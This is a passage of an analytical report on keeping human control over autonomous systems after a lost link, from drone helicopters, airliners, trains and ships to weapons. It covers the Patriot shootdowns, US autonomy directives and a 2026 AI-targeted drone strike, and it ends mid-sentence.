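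The helicopter should have returned to the airfield at once and landed, but a Navy spokesman said this "did not happen as planned". It flew north-west towards Washington instead. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it covered about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the capital's restricted zone. It was still about 40 miles from the city, according to a Navy spokesman cited in CBS News's *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

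The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, and the helicopter landed at Webster Field, part of the same air station. IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course* repeats a New York Times figure of about 30 minutes without control. At 23 miles in half an hour, the helicopter would have needed roughly another 50 minutes to reach Washington, which was enough time to send fighters but not much to find out why it had not followed its instructions. Flying magazine mentions no conflicts with crewed aircraft.

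The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user action combined with the software error. If so, an operator on the ground could disrupt the return procedure, even though it was designed to work without one. The second station's success suggests that the helicopter could still receive commands. If the fault had also disabled its receiver, the flight would have ended only when the fuel ran out or the fighters shot it down.

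### Rules for flying beyond the pilot's sight

Lost-link procedures matter most when the pilot can't see the drone. In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), it would cover low-altitude flights without passengers, such as deliveries and inspections.

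AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. A transport department official said in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the final text would be close to the proposal, but operators can't rely on that until the FAA publishes the rule.

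One proposed change would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. This affects the assumption that a returning drone has a clear route, because a light aircraft pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way, and a drone that relies on broadcasts won't detect an aircraft that sends none. AVweb also mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

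The European Union has had common rules for longer. Under Regulation 2019/947, most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into a "specific" category. The operator either assesses the risks and applies to the national aviation authority for permission, or declares that the flight fits a standard scenario with fixed limits. The companion product rules require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to other people. The manufacturer decides whether the drone hovers, returns or lands.

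### The 737 MAX and an override that existed

An aircraft can also crash even when people aboard have an override within reach. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, each with two pilots, crashed after one automatic function of their flight controls failed. The first was a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and the second was an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

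The function, called MCAS, tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots could trim the nose back up with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and reached their destination. The crew on the next flight, which crashed, didn't use them.

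Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees each time, so a pilot who responded after four seconds would have about 1.1 degrees to correct, rising to the full 2.5 after ten seconds.

Four seconds is longer than the 2.7 that drivers averaged in takeover experiments, but those drivers received a signal to take over. The airline pilots had to work out what was wrong while the false reading also set off a stall warning and made their speed and height displays disagree. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out these alerts. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the system's stop-and-start movement didn't look much like the continuous runaway that pilots had trained for.

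By the time of the second accident, pilots knew about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. The crew was left with a hand wheel, which the force of the air makes very hard to turn at high speed. The flight data indicate that the trim motor had power again shortly before the last nose-down movement.

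Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and limits its movement so that pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These changes make it less important for pilots to diagnose a fault quickly, which is sounder than expecting every crew to do so in four seconds.

### Driverless trains

Braking works much better as a safety response for a train than for an aircraft. The rails fix where the train can go, and the signalling system is meant to keep the next train at a distance. The emergency brakes are usually fail-safe, so a burst air pipe or a power cut applies them. A driverless metro train running at 20 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in 20 seconds and 200 metres.

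A fire in a tunnel is the main exception. Suppose a carriage is burning 800 metres from the next station. At 15 m/s the train reaches it in about a minute, and passengers can walk out onto a platform. If the train stops in the tunnel, they have to walk along a narrow walkway for 13 minutes at 1 m/s, perhaps in smoke. A passenger alarm in a tunnel should therefore normally alert the control centre and let the train continue to the station before it brakes. The same applies to a long bridge with no walkway.

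The train can't always continue, because the fire may have damaged its power supply or another train may be at the platform. Controllers then have to cut the power to the live rail, stop trains on the neighbouring track and set the tunnel fans to blow smoke away from the escape route. On a train with no staff, they also have to direct the passengers by loudspeaker, and some passengers will open the doors without waiting for instructions.

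Keeping trains apart depends on knowing where they are. On 22 June 2009, just before 5 pm, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station, an accident described in the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and some 52 were taken to hospital, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure*. The trains weren't driverless, but an automatic system controlled the distance between them, much as it would for driverless trains.

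Metro located trains with track circuits. Equipment beside the line sends a signal through a section of rail to a receiver, and a train's wheels short-circuit the signal. When the receiver gets no signal, the system treats the section as occupied. This makes the design fail-safe for most faults, since a broken rail or a dead transmitter also stops the signal.

At Fort Totten, faulty equipment produced a signal that imitated the real one. The receiver picked it up even though train 214 was standing on the section, so the control system treated the track as empty. The NTSB explained in its recommendations after the accident that the system should have sent the following train, number 112, a speed that kept it clear of train 214, but the system did not do so.

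Metro had an earlier warning in 2005, when two near-collisions near Rosslyn station also followed a loss of train detection. Its engineers then developed a better test, but Metro never used it across the network. The test would have found the faulty circuit before the accident, according to NRC's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011), a case study on safety culture by the US nuclear regulator. Software can add a simple second check, since a train that disappears from the detection system between two stations must still be somewhere on the line.

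### Ships that take kilometres to stop

Ships stop by running the propeller in reverse, and water provides far less grip than a road. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, limits stopping distance in its *Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002). According to the marine engine maker Wärtsilä, the limit for a full-astern stop is 15 ship lengths, though a national authority may adjust it for some large ships. A 300-metre ship that just meets the limit travels 4.5 km before stopping. If it slows evenly from 15 knots (7.7 m/s), stopping takes about 19 minutes. Steering around an obstacle is often quicker, if there is room.

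Once stopped, a ship drifts with the wind and current. If a disabled ship is 6 nautical miles from a rocky coast and drifting towards it at 2 knots, a tug has three hours to reach it. That is much longer than a falling drone allows, but a crewless ship has nobody aboard to repair the engine.

IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code, published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), applies to cargo ships, excludes warships and isn't binding yet. IMO expects a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, after a period of collecting experience, and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

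The code is built around an "operational envelope", a description of what the ship can do and under which conditions. A ship can remain within its envelope when one system fails. For example, if a radar fails and a spare takes over, the ship is in a "degraded state" but can carry on. If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. If the fallback also fails, contingency plans apply.

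The code doesn't prescribe the fallback states. Each ship's designers define them, and the national authority approves them. The following are illustrations.

| Fallback state | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly along the route | The link is down but navigation works | Traffic the system can't handle |
| Hold position under power | Open water and moderate weather | The propulsion fails or the fuel runs out |
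| Anchor | Shallow water outside shipping lanes | The anchor drags or damages a cable |
| Drift | Propulsion has failed far from land | Wind and current carry the ship ashore |

A ship may need several fallback states on one voyage, since anchoring is impossible in deep ocean and drifting is dangerous in a harbour entrance. The code therefore allows for more than one fallback state and, where the risk assessment requires it, for more than one independent state to be available at any time. It should be possible to activate the anchor remotely or automatically. The approved record for each ship should list what triggers each state and, if there are several, the order in which they apply.

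A lost link or an intrusion at the remote control centre can be a reason for a ship to enter a fallback state. After an intrusion, the operators should be able to shut down the centre's communications through a separate mechanism, and the ship should stay in a fallback state until a secure centre or someone aboard can take control. Only one location may control the ship at a time, to prevent contradictory orders, but operators must still be able to switch to another station when one fails, as the Fire Scout's operators did.

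Under the code, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. A human master stays responsible throughout, ashore or aboard, and must be aboard if anyone else is. Operators should also have "ample time" to understand the situation before taking over. Even with an immediate override, if an operator ashore needs five minutes to work out why a ship is turning, the ship covers more than 2 km at 15 knots before the operator gives the correct order. Adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one may require a fresh review under the code, which is sensible because the operator may be watching one ship when the other needs attention.

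The section on fallback states sets no maximum time for a ship to enter one and no limit on how far it may drift while in it. That flexibility is understandable in a voluntary code covering everything from coastal barges to ocean-going container ships. But it means two authorities could approve very different arrangements for similar ships, at least until the mandatory version arrives.

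## Weapons an operator can still call off

An abort means calling off an attack after someone has launched or activated the weapon. It is possible only while the weapon can still receive commands and has room to turn away. Once the weapon is closing on its target, the operator may have only seconds to act.

### Four chances to halt an attack

| Point in the attack | What the operator can do | Main limit |
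|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Leave the weapon off, or restrict its targets, area and hours | Nobody can foresee everything that will enter the area |
| During the search | Recall the weapon or narrow its search | The operator has to notice that something has changed |
| After target selection | Reject the target | The picture may come only from the weapon's own sensors |
| Final approach | Order the weapon to break off | Delays on the link and the time the weapon needs to turn |

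How many of these chances an operator really has depends on the type of weapon.

**Ship and missile defences** often have an automatic mode, in which a computer detects incoming objects, classifies them and fires unless the crew intervenes. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, cites the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as systems with several levels of autonomy. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012.

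Automatic modes exist because the crew has so little time. In this illustration, the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from a ship's radar at 20 metres until the missile is about 28 km away. The ship's interceptor flies at 900 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship.

| Speed of incoming missile | From detection to impact | Latest time to fire after detection |
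|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 70 s |
| 900 m/s | 31 s | 20 s |

If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, she can deal with two of the faster missiles before it's too late for a third. The crew therefore mainly decides whether to switch to automatic mode and which speeds and directions count as a threat. The system may then search for targets, select them and fire within half a minute. The crew can still order some interceptors to self-destruct in flight, but not shells from a gun.

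**Loitering munitions** leave the operator more time. These drones carry a warhead and circle over an area until they find a target or receive one. An operator can recall one during the search, and some models also accept an abort command during the final dive.

Suppose the munition dives at 50 m/s. The video reaches the operator half a second late, she takes 3 seconds to recognise a mistake and press the abort button, the command takes another half second to arrive, and the munition needs 2 seconds to turn away. That makes 6 seconds, or 300 metres of flight. If a child walks into view when the munition is 250 metres away, the operator can't prevent the strike, even if she is attentive and the link never drops out.

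A munition still carries a live warhead after the operator aborts its attack. If it has enough battery, it can resume circling or fly to a recovery area. With 30 seconds of battery left, it can only come down nearby, so the operator also needs to know where the empty ground is.

**Lock-on drones** can have the shortest abort window of the three. The operator marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone towards it. Designers use this method because jamming or hills often break the link near the target. If a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 400 metres from the target, nobody can call it off during the last 16 seconds.

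Making the drone abort the attack whenever the link fails would defeat the purpose of the lock, so the operator's last dependable chance to stop it is before she confirms the target. If the truck she marked then stops beside a crowd, software that only follows its target will still steer the drone into the truck.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

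The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had mistaken the Tornado for one because of its flight profile as it began its descent. Its classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

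The battery also queried the aircraft's identification, friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a radio query with a code, but got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the crew didn't know about, most likely in its power supply. A ground check before the flight had found nothing wrong, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq used a simpler, unencrypted code that could have provided a second check, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew launched the missile themselves. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from other units.

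The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Automation bias may have played a part, but the army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

US Central Command reached a similar conclusion about the crew. The Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that investigators found no negligence. The British board considered the rules too weak to keep a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing on it.

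A silent transponder is poor evidence that a target is hostile, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every hostile missile, 1% of the aircraft have a faulty IFF, and 10% of those descend in a way that fits the missile criteria. The battery then gets one false alarm for every real missile, so a crew that fires at every alarm is wrong half the time. If tighter criteria matched only 1% of the aircraft with a faulty IFF and still caught every missile, about 1 alarm in 11 would be a friendly aircraft.

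On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for an Iraqi missile and shot it down. The pilot, Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This second loss came ten days after the Tornado's, so it is hard to blame one faulty transponder for both.

The British recommendations dealt mainly with identification and planning. They included an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and closer coordination over who was using the airspace. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on them was under way.

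The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 review of Patriot that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended involving operators more and giving them more control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

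### Accidents in training and testing

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired into neighbouring gun positions during an exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training centre, killing nine soldiers. The cause is disputed. An army spokesman said soon afterwards that officers assumed a mechanical problem, while some press reports suggested a fault in the gun's computerised controls.

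Neither explanation for the deaths at Lohatlha requires the gun to have selected the soldiers as targets, though the case often appears in lists of autonomous weapons that killed the wrong people. It is better evidence of how little a supervisor can do beside a malfunctioning gun. A gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second, so if a person takes 2 seconds to reach the stop, it has already fired about 37 rounds.

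A separate switch that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrels leave a permitted arc would act much sooner than a person. It would help with a control fault and many mechanical ones, because it works regardless of why the gun has turned. It wouldn't help if a hot or damaged round went off without an electrical signal.

The US Navy's drone-boat accidents in 2025 happened during tests. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled off California and another had hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water. According to Reuters, software failures and human error both contributed.

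In the collision, a stopped machine became an obstacle for one still moving, as happens with driverless cars. The towing accident is more like a factory robot restarting with someone inside its fence, since the crew had reason to expect a boat under tow to stay passive. Using a switch to physically disconnect the engine before anyone attached the line would have protected the crew from both a software fault and a mistaken command.

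Neither accident involved an attack, so they provide little evidence about target selection. But a navy that can't keep a towed boat's engine off can't yet rely on an abort command once the same boat is armed.

### The US rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects targets itself, without a person approving each one.

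The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

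This classification can be misleading about whether a weapon can still be stopped once it is in use. A lock-on drone that nobody can recall is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, while a ship's gun that chooses its own targets is autonomous even if an officer beside it can switch it off.

| Situation | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| The weapon can't finish within the time, area or other limits its commander intended | It ends the engagement or gets further operator input before continuing |
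| An operator-supervised weapon fails | The operator can end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs |
| A weapon's AI behaves in an unintended way | The department is able to disengage or deactivate it |
| Communications degrade | Designers reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level; the text sets no particular action |

The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre concludes that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive gives no maximum, so a commander could intend a search lasting ten minutes over one field or two days over a province. The 2023 text also replaced the requirement to ensure that weapons respect their limits with a requirement for "sufficient confidence" that they will.

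If a weapon reaches one of its limits while the link is down, it can't get operator input, so the only action the directive permits is ending the engagement. If the link fails while the weapon is still within its limits, the directive doesn't require it to stop searching, even though the operator can no longer abort.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version drops that sentence and lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

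A review by senior officials still provides some of the old rule's protection. Unless an exemption applies, a weapon with any mode in which it is intended to act autonomously needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails would presumably have such a mode. But the officials could approve that design, whereas the old rule prohibited it for semi-autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

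The exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as missiles and aircraft, but not against people. Until 2023, people had to be on site with these weapons, where they could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. Scharre points out that the new text removes this requirement. A supervised weapon can now be put on an uncrewed boat without special approval, and its supervisor may be able to stop it only by radio.

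When a weapon defends a crewed ship, the exemption covers only attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle, but this limit doesn't apply when it defends an uncrewed vessel or vehicle. The difference seems hard to justify in terms of being able to stop the weapon, since the crewed ship has someone aboard to pull a switch.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would help officials decide which weapons need review, but they alone wouldn't add a rule for when a weapon loses its link to its operator.

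### What has changed in 2026

US officials ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026 but had not released the new version by late September. The most useful addition would be a rule for what must happen when an operator loses the ability to abort. Other documents suggest that the department is more interested in speed.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April. The revision describes future systems in which AI, rather than a person, starts an action and people monitor it. It also suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems, while acknowledging that these raise serious moral and legal problems.

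A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be accurate, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official described the present. But under the arrangement that chapter describes, an attack goes ahead unless the person monitoring it intervenes.

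The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the department's own guidelines encourage monitoring, and the office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the watchdog's recommendation to deal with the shortage but was unlikely to hire more staff, according to the report.

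The number of weapons to supervise may grow quickly. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned path to a dedicated autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The Army also wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 financial year.

### Whether a power to abort is real control

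People who count the power to abort an attack as human control argue that it lets a person correct mistakes the weapon can't detect. An operator watching a loitering munition's video may notice that the supposed soldiers are carrying farm tools. She can stop the attack even if she didn't choose the target, and because she can stop it, she shares responsibility if she lets it continue.

Critics reply that a person with a few seconds and no independent information can only approve what the machine proposes. The Tornado case supports much of this. The missile crew had a minute, much longer than a munition's final dive, and had to launch the missile themselves, which gave them more formal control than an abort button would have. But they had lost access to the wider picture of the airspace, and their identification check misled them.

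The case also shows a weakness in the critics' argument. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have corrected itself, without their having to prove that the aircraft was friendly. Extra time can therefore help even people with a single source of information, provided that source is still taking measurements and their orders allow them to wait. If the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew, so better criteria and a working link to headquarters would have been fairer than relying on their nerve.

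The power to abort an attack prevents a mistake only if every step works. Suppose an operator notices half of the attacks that have the wrong target, decides in time in 60% of those cases, and has a working link 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, she prevents 24% of the wrong attacks (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). That is a real benefit, but about three-quarters of the wrong attacks still go ahead.

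The benefit can disappear if the armed force launches more weapons because it can abort them. With these figures, 100 attacks without an abort button hit one wrong target on average. If the force launches 500 attacks because one operator can now supervise many weapons, it hits 3.8 wrong targets on average, even if the extra workload doesn't slow her down. It probably would slow her down, and jamming during a large attack could block all the abort commands at once.

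An abort button therefore doesn't always give a person control over a weapon. A crew tracking a slow aircraft for ten minutes, with a second radar and a line to headquarters, can make a real decision. An operator who receives a blurred picture four seconds before impact has too little time and information to do so, and in the example of the diving munition her command would arrive too late anyway. In her case, human control depends on the decision to launch and on the limits on time, area and targets that someone set beforehand.

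If the link to the operator is lost, a weapon that needs the operator's confirmation before attacking will not attack, but one that attacks unless the operator aborts will go ahead.

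## Weapons launched without a link to an operator

Some weapons have no link to an operator from the moment of launch, so nobody can abort their attacks. They always carry on without a link, so the lost-link dilemma is resolved in advance. The people who launch such a weapon can restrict what it does only before launch, with settings and mechanisms that work without a command.

### Why armies remove the link

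Militaries launch weapons without a link to an operator mainly because of jamming. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A radio link can also give away the operator's position. A drone that neither sends nor receives radio signals avoids both problems.

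Drones can also get around jamming in other ways. Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that jammers cannot block. The operator can still see the drone's video and abort the attack, but the cable limits range and can snag or break. In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

Ukraine has relied more on software aboard the drone, mostly in lock-on drones like those in the previous section. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a lock-on module from $150. It claims that the module makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit and adds 10% to 20% to its cost. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate and added 20% to the cost, each hit would cost 40% less. These are the company's own figures, but they help explain why both armies now use such software routinely.

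A drone that chooses its own target can use the same airframe, camera and computer as one that locks on to a target chosen by an operator. An army that already has lock-on drones therefore mainly needs different software to do without the operator.

### Limits that replace a stop

| Limit set before launch | What it restricts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the software may attack | It mistakes something harmless for a target, or the chosen type includes civilian objects |
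| Area | Where the weapon may search | The weapon misjudges its own position |
| Duration | How long it may search | People arrive before the time runs out |
| Number of attacks | How much harm one weapon can do | An army launches many weapons at once |
| Self-destruction | What the weapon can do after reaching another limit | The charge fails, or explodes near people |
| Self-neutralisation | Whether the warhead stays dangerous | The mechanism fails, and nobody can see that from outside |

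A limit on target type works much better in a small area. In an invented example, a drone looking for a tank meets it and 500 other vehicles in random order. The drone mistakes 1 in 200 of the other vehicles for a tank and attacks the first match. Even if it always recognises the tank, it has about a 63% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If its operators can confine the search to an area with the tank and only 50 other vehicles, the chance falls to about 12%. But if the tank leaves that smaller area after launch, any attack is a mistake, and the drone has about a 22% chance of making one.

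An area limit depends on navigation. If jamming blocks satellite positioning too, the weapon has to estimate its position from camera images or its own movements. An error of 2% of the distance flown would be 280 metres after 14 km. To keep the weapon inside a square 1 km wide, its operators would then have to set a square only 440 metres wide, which has less than a fifth of the area.

The limit on duration comes closest to replacing a supervisor, because less can change during a short search. Suppose the target area is empty at the last check and people then enter at random, on average one every two hours. The chance that someone has entered is 8% after 10 minutes, 22% after 30 minutes and 39% after an hour. These times run from the last check, so they include the flight to the area as well as the search.

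### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to fly around a building near the petrol station.

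The New York Times published the story on 24 August, and the other accounts draw on its investigation. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the newspaper that no person had steered the drone and that its software had chosen the exact target.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering | The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator | A drone following a stored route doesn't need an antenna either |
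| The software could choose targets | An unencrypted computer module held terrain images and code listing what to attack | Accounts differ on which drone the module came from |
| The drone was aiming at propane tanks | Its developers had apparently trained the software to recognise them | Investigators consider this the most likely target, not a certain one |

Sources disagree about which drone the module came from. Hindustan Times attributes it to the drone that killed the three people. The Insider mentions modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says the journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the code came from one of those, investigators had to infer that the fatal drone ran the same software. That inference is plausible, because Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator».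 Nu e o glumă* describes an analysis of debris from this attack and others in the city, but it is weaker evidence than code read from the fatal drone itself.

Nvidia, the US chipmaker, confirmed that the module in the newspaper's photographs was its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that starts at $249. The company says it doesn't sell the product in Russia, though resellers do offer it. Nvidia identified only the hardware, so any account of the software depends on the Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side in the war.

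Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said her claim depends on the findings being right. It does not cover the killing of soldiers or other countries' weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) applies "fully autonomous" to the whole drone rather than just its targeting, but people still picked the petrol station and the type of object to attack.

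If the investigators are right, the drone stayed within at least two of its preset limits, which set where it went and what kind of object it looked for. But those limits applied to what it aimed at, and the people it killed were near a wall it hit on the way. An operator with live video might have seen the building in time to turn away. A shorter search or fewer permitted attacks would have changed nothing, because the drone attacked once, soon after it arrived. Choosing a petrol station in a city put civilians at risk before any software was involved.

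### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

Drones without an operator may have killed soldiers two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test in which ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The test became public only in June 2026.

The account comes largely from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker, who said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. A developer has a reason to make a weapon sound effective, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites no forensic evidence comparable to the module from Zaporizhzhia. It is therefore much less certain what these drones could recognise, or whether they could tell a soldier from anyone else.

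Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the choice of area largely determined what the drones attacked. Choosing an area protects civilians only if none enter it. It doesn't protect a soldier who surrenders after the launch, or one who is too badly wounded to fight, although the laws of war prohibit attacking either. With a link, a supervisor watching the video could at least try to call off the drone. If the first two of ten drones kill the only soldiers in the field, the other eight may go on searching.

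Ukraine has since tested another system. Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian news report, reports a claim by the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that fully autonomous weapons attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. A drone with no link sends back no pictures, so confirming his claim would take satellite images, another drone or witnesses on the ground.

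### From drifting mines to searching drones

The idea that a weapon should become harmless once nobody controls it is more than a century old. Hague Convention VIII, a treaty of 1907 on naval mines, followed a war between Russia and Japan in which loose mines had endangered civilian ships. It includes these rules:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it.
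- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

A mechanism inside the weapon can act on each of these events without receiving a message. Designers could use similar triggers for a drone, such as reaching a set time after launch, leaving the permitted area, or missing the target.

The torpedo rule would have been the most relevant in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone missed its target and still killed people, but it is hard to apply to drones. A torpedo that misses usually runs on through open water, which leaves time to disarm it. A drone can hit a wall a fraction of a second after going off course, so its fuse would have to stay inactive until the drone had a clear path to the target.

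Amended Protocol II, which governments agreed in 1996, set numerical limits for land mines. They apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Each mine needs a self-destruct mechanism, which blows it up, and a backup that deactivates it, for instance because a battery it needs runs down for good. At most 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 mines, this allows:

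| Time after delivery | Mines that haven't self-destructed | Mines that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 120 days | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10 |

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 99% of them, leaving no more than 10 live. That is demanding, because one fault may affect both mechanisms. If a bad batch of electronics broke the backup in 5% of those 1,000 mines, at least 50 would stay live, five times the limit.

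The deactivated mines still contain explosive, and nobody can tell by looking which mines are still live. Suppose the 10,000 mines lie in 20 fields of equal size. After 120 days, each field has a 39% chance of containing at least one live mine and may hold 50 unexploded mines. Somebody has to clear every unexploded mine before a farmer can safely plough.

A weapon that moves and searches needs tighter limits than a mine:

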